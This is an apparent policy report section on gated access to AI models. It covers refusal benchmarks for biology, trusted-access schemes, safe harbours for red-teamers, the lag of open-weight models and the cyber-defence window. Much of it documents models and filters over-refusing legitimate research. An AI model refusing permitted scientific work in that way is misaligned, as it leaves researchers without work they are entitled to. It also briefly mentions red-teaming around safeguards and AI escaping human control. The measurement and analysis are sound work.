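OpenAI could test its rivals' open-weight models because anyone can download them. People who want to study a closed model, or use one for work that resembles misuse, can do only what the developer's filters and account rules allow. These restrictions most affect scientists in fields such as virology and computer security, and researchers who test the models. Benchmarks have measured some of these effects, but the only evidence for others is complaints.

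### How a small error rate falls on a few people

A classifier can be right almost all the time and still block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100, are malicious. If the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 505 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

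If *p* is the malicious share of requests, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one caught is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*).

A perfect catch rate would lower the figure only to 500. Cutting *f* to a tenth would lower it to about 50.

The 50,000 mistakes would not be spread evenly across users. Suppose 1% of requests come from virologists, toxicologists and others whose questions sound dangerous, and the classifier makes all its mistakes on them. It would then block half of their requests, while everyone else would be unaffected, even though the overall error rate is still 0.5%.

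The filter may still be a good idea. A wrongly blocked request may delay someone by a few minutes, while a single malicious request could contribute to a catastrophe. But most malicious requests would not have led to an attack anyway, so blocking 99 of them prevents fewer than 99 attacks.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 measured

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 144 benign biology questions, ten times each. Most models answered more than 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and their refusals were concentrated on harmless questions about risky subjects. Both models also refused over 95% of the benchmark's 398 hazardous prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%.

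The hazardous set includes 149 prompts about dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think public models should refuse these prompts but verified scientists should get answers. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct even when the person asking is a vaccine researcher with an ordinary account, so it measures only part of what virologists lose.

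Models refuse design tasks far more often than general questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target protein. The last column below shows refusals of the riskiest version minus refusals of the harmless one, so a high number means the model distinguishes well between them.

| Model | Harmless human protein | Protein from a serious pathogen | Toxin, or protein from a tightly controlled pathogen | Difference in points |
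|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

GPT-5.5 refused more tasks about human proteins than about proteins from serious pathogens, which is hard to justify however one judges the risk. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 already refused every task in the riskiest group. The stricter safeguards may have made Opus 4.7 harder to trick, but the benchmark did not test this.

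Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless tasks, but this result looks doubtful because Marshall and colleagues found the model among the more permissive ones. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. How each team accessed the model or scored its answers may also have mattered.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that work through a task in many steps. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 that conceal a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. In one hidden-hazard task, the agent was asked to help produce a protein from an attached file but was not told that the protein was toxic.

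Depending on the model and the software around it, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination of model and software refused routine tasks more often than hidden hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" more than to the biology. They wrote the hidden hazards to avoid such words, so filters of this kind were bound to do badly in the comparison. They don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task.

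None of these benchmarks measured lost time or delayed discoveries, and the evidence for those is anecdotal. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described leaving a research task running overnight before a deadline and finding that the filter had stopped it. Another user complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that OpenAI's tools blocked even debugging and literature searches. The benchmark results make such accounts plausible, but the accounts can't show how common the problem is.

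There are fewer comparable measurements for security research, but OpenAI loosened its safeguards for approved defenders in August, after frontier models had refused many of their requests.

### What the developers changed

The anonymous biologist who complained in June about Claude Fable 5 was largely right. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

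In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported, without giving a starting rate, that this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Most of the requests that the first version blocked were therefore ones Anthropic was willing to allow once it could recognise them. In the hypothetical service, the same cut would reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests per malicious request caught from 505 to about 76, if the catch rate did not fall.

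The August change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results the company obtained with its Mythos and Opus models. For a time, Anthropic's own staff could use its strongest model for biology research, while most outside biologists could not.

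A retest of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that stricter safeguards need not block more ordinary work. When Marshall and colleagues tested the model again in July, a few weeks after their first test, its refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to benign ones had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Such fast changes make it hard for a laboratory to plan around a model, because the model may refuse a dual-use task in July that it performed in May.

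### How a life scientist gets an exemption

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers", and it offers selected institutions less restricted services through the program. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for selected enterprise customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). It also offers the model to vetted developers of defences against biological threats.

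OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for access to its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if anyone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, at its sole discretion.

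Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The program was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, but by November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

### Who the checks leave out

A large drug company has a compliance department, background checks and lawyers who can assess an open-ended liability. A three-person biotechnology firm may do equally legitimate work, but it can hardly separate sensitive duties among its staff, and one claim could bankrupt it. An independent researcher has no institutional mission for the project to fit. The forum user who complained about debugging also thought that OpenAI's scheme was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join. The user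 may have been mistaken, since the application form lists no such limit, but confusion about eligibility also keeps people out.

Security researchers face a similar divide, since individuals can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. Institutions outside rich countries may also find it harder to prove their credentials, as Sandbrink warned in 2023. Neither company seems to publish approval rates by country or size of organisation, so how often this happens is unknown. Publishing these rates would take little effort and reveal little to an attacker.

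Both companies also subsidise scientists' access to their models. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions worldwide, and OpenAI promised free access to 100,000 academics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI's scheme requires an institutional email address, which again excludes unaffiliated researchers. These offers help poorly funded biologists pay for a model, but are of limited use if the filter blocks their work.

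### How far the comparison with gene synthesis holds

Biosecurity specialists reply that life scientists already accept such checks. Gene synthesis companies screen both the customer and the DNA sequence. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need approval from safety committees and, in the United States, government clearance for staff who work with the most tightly controlled pathogens. The specialists argue that giving a software company proof of affiliation is a small burden by comparison.

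The comparison with DNA synthesis screening works well for the narrow set of requests that would help someone obtain or enhance a dangerous pathogen, but less well for everything else that a classifier blocks. A synthesis company can check an order against known pathogen sequences, and an employee can ask the customer about any match. A chatbot's filter has only the wording of a question as evidence of its purpose, and it usually stops the work without any follow-up questions. A student who wants an explanation of how viruses enter cells has never had to pass a check like those for ordering viral DNA.

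Laboratory oversight usually involves colleagues who understand the project and can discuss a decision, whereas biologists refused by an AI developer deal with a company that can change its terms by posting an update. Comparing AI access checks with laboratory oversight supports vetting for dual-use work, but developers would need to offer human review and a proper appeal before their checks resembled the ones scientists already accept.

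### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

People who test AI models for flaws have to do things the terms of service usually forbid, such as trying to get around safeguards. The developer may suspend their accounts or, in principle, sue them. In early 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image company Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce film scenes. There is no public count of such bans. It is even harder to measure how much research the threat of a ban or lawsuit prevents, because people rarely announce studies they decided not to do.

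Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects the researchers' accounts from suspension. Both matter because a promise not to sue doesn't help researchers who can't finish a study after losing their accounts. Since developers cannot easily tell a tester from an attacker, the paper proposed letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, with an independent route for appeals. This would also make it harder for companies to admit only sympathetic researchers.

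Adoption has been partial, and the clearest example is the EU's 2025 Code of Practice. Its signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who test their released models, provided the evaluators respect safety, privacy and disclosure rules. Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free access, but they set the admission criteria themselves, so researchers they turn away gain little. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend exempting such research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not remove.

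Filters can hinder safety researchers too. The blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more on a harmless task* describes a small, informal test that asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to rewrite harmful requests into safe ones. Some refused more often when the prompt mentioned safety research. One such test of old models is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that stating an honest purpose does not always help.

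### Research that a service cannot support

Researchers with an ordinary account see only a model's answers, so they cannot trace how the network stores a fact or retrain the model without certain data. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who can examine a model's internal activity are more effective at breaking its safeguards, which makes their results more reliable.

A developer could support some of this work without handing over the weights. It could run a researcher's analysis on its own machines and return the results, or use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hides the model from the researcher and the test data from the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once and that such tools remain inefficient for very large computations. Even modest access has risks, because outsiders can use the probabilities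 a model assigns to possible next words to work out design details the company wants to keep secret.

Outside researchers therefore do most of this work on open-weight models. Many of their findings probably apply to closed models too, but only the developers and the few evaluators they give access to can check whether they do.

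## How long restriction can hold, and whether it is the right aim

Blocked questions and suspended accounts are easier to justify if a restriction keeps a capability from misusers for years, or if defenders make good use of a shorter delay. Writers on AI policy disagree about which to expect. They made most of their arguments in 2024 and 2025, and events in 2026 tested parts of them.

### Treating chips like uranium

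Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offer one of the most extensive plans for non-proliferation. They expect rival superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might bring one of them dominance. Terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so the plan tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of their hands through three kinds of control:

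- **Chips:** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records put them. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Weights:** Developers would protect model weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from employees who might leak them out of conviction. Governments would agree to prohibit the publication of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.
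- **Safeguards:** Developers would combine refusal training, filters and identity checks, and governments would test them. If someone used a model to cause severe harm, the law would presume its developer partly responsible.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want several controls because they expect each one to fail sometimes. They also write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Critics often overlook this concession, perhaps because the chapter is almost entirely about controls and sets no date for ending them.

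### A capability that keeps getting cheaper

One of those critics is Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), she accepted that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that society was not ready for them. But she doubted that governments could contain the necessary capabilities for more than a couple of years.

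Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at a given time. Few organisations can afford the enormous computing clusters needed to build such models, so governments can realistically keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Developing it may be very expensive at first, but reproducing it gets cheaper every year. Preventing terrorism means restricting a fixed capability, since an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

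Toner argues that controls on AI would become more intrusive and less effective as more people became able to train or run a dangerous model. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks export controls on chips could still limit who builds the largest clusters, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

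She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. In that time, operators of critical infrastructure could learn what attacks to expect, software companies could build the newest models into their defences, and governments could improve DNA screening and disease monitoring. The buffer gets longer if developers delay open releases, or if researchers can predict a capability before it appears.

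Toner acknowledges that this could fail if several threats arrive at once, if repairs take too long, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Resilience and concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject the comparison with nuclear controls, go further than Toner and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that non-proliferation can make society less safe. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a single flaw could expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defences that depend on secrecy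 also fail all at once when weights leak. Only the approved companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They would also cautiously encourage competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

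*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, sets a higher standard of justification for measures that respond to harm that has not yet happened, restrict people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 arguably did all three.

The essay describes the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is a good warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas giving more people a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not automatically protect anyone.

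The essay's example of automated bug-finding tools is closer to the cyber problem. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more closely. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early internet worms gave attackers the advantage for a time, and that AI could do the same while schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

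Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe more systematically what such defence involves. Filtering, refusal training and access limits change what AI can do or who can use it. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and tries to reduce the harm that follows, at one of three points. For an attack on a power grid, the measures might be:

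- **Avoidance:** agreements between countries to prosecute attackers, which would discourage attempts.
- **Defence:** AI-assisted security software and shared warnings, which would make an attempt less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy:** backup equipment and repair plans, which would shorten a blackout.

Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to restriction, just as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. This seems more accurate than treating the two as rivals. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic restricted a model to give defenders a head start, so the restriction was itself a way of building resilience.

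### Agreement about short delays

All of these writers can accept a short delay. Hendrycks and colleagues want time to build resilience, and Toner sees value in the months or years before open equivalents of new models come out. Kapoor and Narayanan write that restricting advanced systems may help in the short run. Critics of chip controls can also favour monitoring. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, and recommends concentrating on the cloud services and identity checks that people go through to reach a model.

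When Toner questions advocates of non-proliferation, she finds that many want only modest measures, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Some of them worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorism, but talk about terrorism because it sounds more respectable. She thinks this makes them less credible, because the public hears them arguing for permanent surveillance, which many of them don't support.

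The writers still disagree about what should happen when a delay ends. If a dangerous model is about to become freely available and defences are not ready, Hendrycks and colleagues would want governments to stop its publication. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep extending such powers, because each new model would give them a reason to do so.

Some advocates of resilience acknowledge that it is hard to put into practice. Restricting a model may take one order to one company, while resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and software maintainers all to act, and the American federal government is not good at coordinating such work. A delay of a few months may therefore be too short to put resilience measures in place.

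### How far open models lag behind

How long restriction can hold depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For the first months of 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, a difference in ability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

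These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a gap estimated at four months could be closer to eight. But the analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

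The best evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns cyber attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

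The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also warns that the figures do not cover biology or predict how soon open models will match the large jump made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

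Later tests suggest that the jump was hard to match. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting browser flaws. Its safeguards did not block these tasks.

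In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A reasonable estimate of the buffer for cyber capabilities in 2026 is therefore about half a year, and perhaps longer after an unusually large jump.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner's claim about costs can be put into a formula. Suppose that training a model with a certain capability first costs *C*, and that this cost falls by a factor of *k* every year. After *t* years it is *C*/*k*ᵗ. A group with a budget of *B* can therefore afford it after

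*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*) years.

Bernardi and colleagues give an early example. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. A tenfold fall in two years means a *k* of about 3.2. Published estimates of *k* range from about 3 to about 60, partly because researchers measure different things. The table applies four values from this range to a capability that first costs $100 million.

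| Yearly fall in cost | Time until it costs $10 million | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

A medium-sized company might have $10 million, while a small group could raise $100,000. Even at the slowest rate, the small group could afford the capability in just over six years. This supports Toner's view that restriction cannot last indefinitely, but the difference between 1.7 and 6.3 years matters for policy because six years might be enough time to build new vaccine factories, while less than two probably would not be.

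Open models caught up much faster than one would expect from most of these figures, mainly because their developers trained them before training became cheap. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have far more than $100,000 to spend, and once they publish a model, anyone can download it for almost nothing. In 2026, the buffer therefore depended more on what a few well-funded companies chose to publish than on what a terrorist group could afford to train.

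This gives some support to the publication ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If every developer near the frontier kept its most dangerous models closed, the buffer might last for years instead of months. But the ban would have to include Chinese developers, and China has no binding rules tied to a model's capability. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that China would cooperate out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, because neither superpower gains from arming terrorists. That is plausible for models that could help cause a pandemic, but less so for models that could help with hacking, because states hack each other.

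The formula leaves out several other things, and they do not all push in the same direction:

- The price of a final training run does not include staff, data or failed experiments, so a newcomer would usually need more money than the formula suggests.
- A group can start from an existing open model and train only the missing skill, which could cost far less than building a model from scratch.
- Estimates of *k* come from general performance. The cost of a biological skill might fall more slowly if the necessary data is scarce.
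- Nothing guarantees that costs will keep falling at the same rate.

People also have to pay to run a model. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer with a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, at least on benchmarks.

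### Theft and distillation

A thief who copies a closed model's weights avoids the cost of training. Hendrycks and colleagues do not believe that companies could protect themselves from the most capable states without ruining their research. A large share of researchers at American AI companies are foreign, including a double-digit percentage who are Chinese nationals, and many would struggle to get a security clearance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore designed their plan to stop terrorists and insiders, and they accept that a superpower might still steal the weights.

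This is a defensible choice for preventing terrorism, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, while a public leak gives it to everyone. Bernardi and colleagues note that in 2023 someone leaked Meta's Llama online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Checking who receives the weights evidently offers little protection if any recipient can pass them on.

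Distillation, training one model on another's answers, does not require stealing the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee. Critics replied that distillation is a common technique and that American companies had themselves trained on other people's work without permission.

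The reply is a fair complaint about double standards, but it does not address the security concern. The accusations are limited by what a company can observe. It can count suspicious requests to its own service, but it cannot see what a rival did with the answers or how much of the rival's progress came from the rival's own research. Distillation and independent work can produce similar results, so outsiders have little basis for judging how far the Chinese models would be from the frontier without distillation.

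Restricted access may slow the copying of hazardous skills in particular. If a classifier blocks advanced hacking requests, a distiller cannot collect many good answers to them. This might help explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary coding but lagged at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible reason for the lag, but the explanation remains a guess without access to Moonshot's training data. A developer that wants this protection would also have to watch its vetted accounts closely, since those accounts can obtain the answers.

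### The export rule that covered weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control closed weights through export law. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mainly limited chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries were exempt from many of these requirements.

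The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download would achieve little. In Toner's terms, this was a frontier target. Open models were only a few months behind, so the rule would have covered any given level of capability for about that long.

The control on weights never took practical effect. Chip makers and cloud companies objected to the rule's limits on their sales, and governments objected to its tiers of countries, which placed some EU members below others. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

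These objections were mostly about chips, so the episode is poor evidence on whether a control on weights alone could have survived. The department issued guidance on Chinese chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and smuggling, but no general control on weights seems to have replaced the one it dropped.

Thirteen months later, the department used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's models within days. The 2025 rule had many faults, but developers could read it in advance. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that the administration also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, and lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. They argue that a government without standing expertise and procedures can only crack down on a dangerous model or accept it.

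### What defenders did with the months they gained

From April 2026, restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to adapt. In Project Glasswing, software owners such as Mozilla repaired flaws quickly, while volunteer maintainers fell far behind. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that companies that control their own software may have needed only a few weeks to adapt.

A security patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Turning a patch into an attack used to require rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it produced working attacks for 8 of them without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish that code. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this when the company turned off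 their safeguards.

By late October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. In tests that Epoch AI published on 29 October, it turned Firefox repairs into working attacks before the corrected browser had reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These tests differ too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison, and finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting one that a repair has revealed. Still, for this one skill the buffer lasted less than seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

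The months of restricted access helped most where one company could write a fix and send it to its users automatically, and less where a hospital or utility had to test an update before installing it or ran software that nobody maintained. There seems to be no public count of how many such organisations improved their defences during 2026, so it is hard to say how much safer the delay made them.

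A six-month delay is much less useful in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment take a long time to prepare, and that complete protection from pathogens is nearly impossible. If governments waited for a dangerous model to appear before starting, a delay as long as the one for Mythos Preview would end before most of these measures were ready. This strengthens the case for restricting biological capabilities longer than cyber ones, and for starting the defensive work before anyone has proved the danger.

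Toner thought that work was already due in April 2025. Researchers could by then clearly foresee models helping novices create known pathogens, so in her view the buffer for that capability had begun. The laboratory trial that summer found no large benefit for novices, which suggests that governments had more time than she feared. But the trial tested mid-2025 models, and how much of that time remains is uncertain. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the few measures that governments can strengthen within months, and Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all consider it useful.
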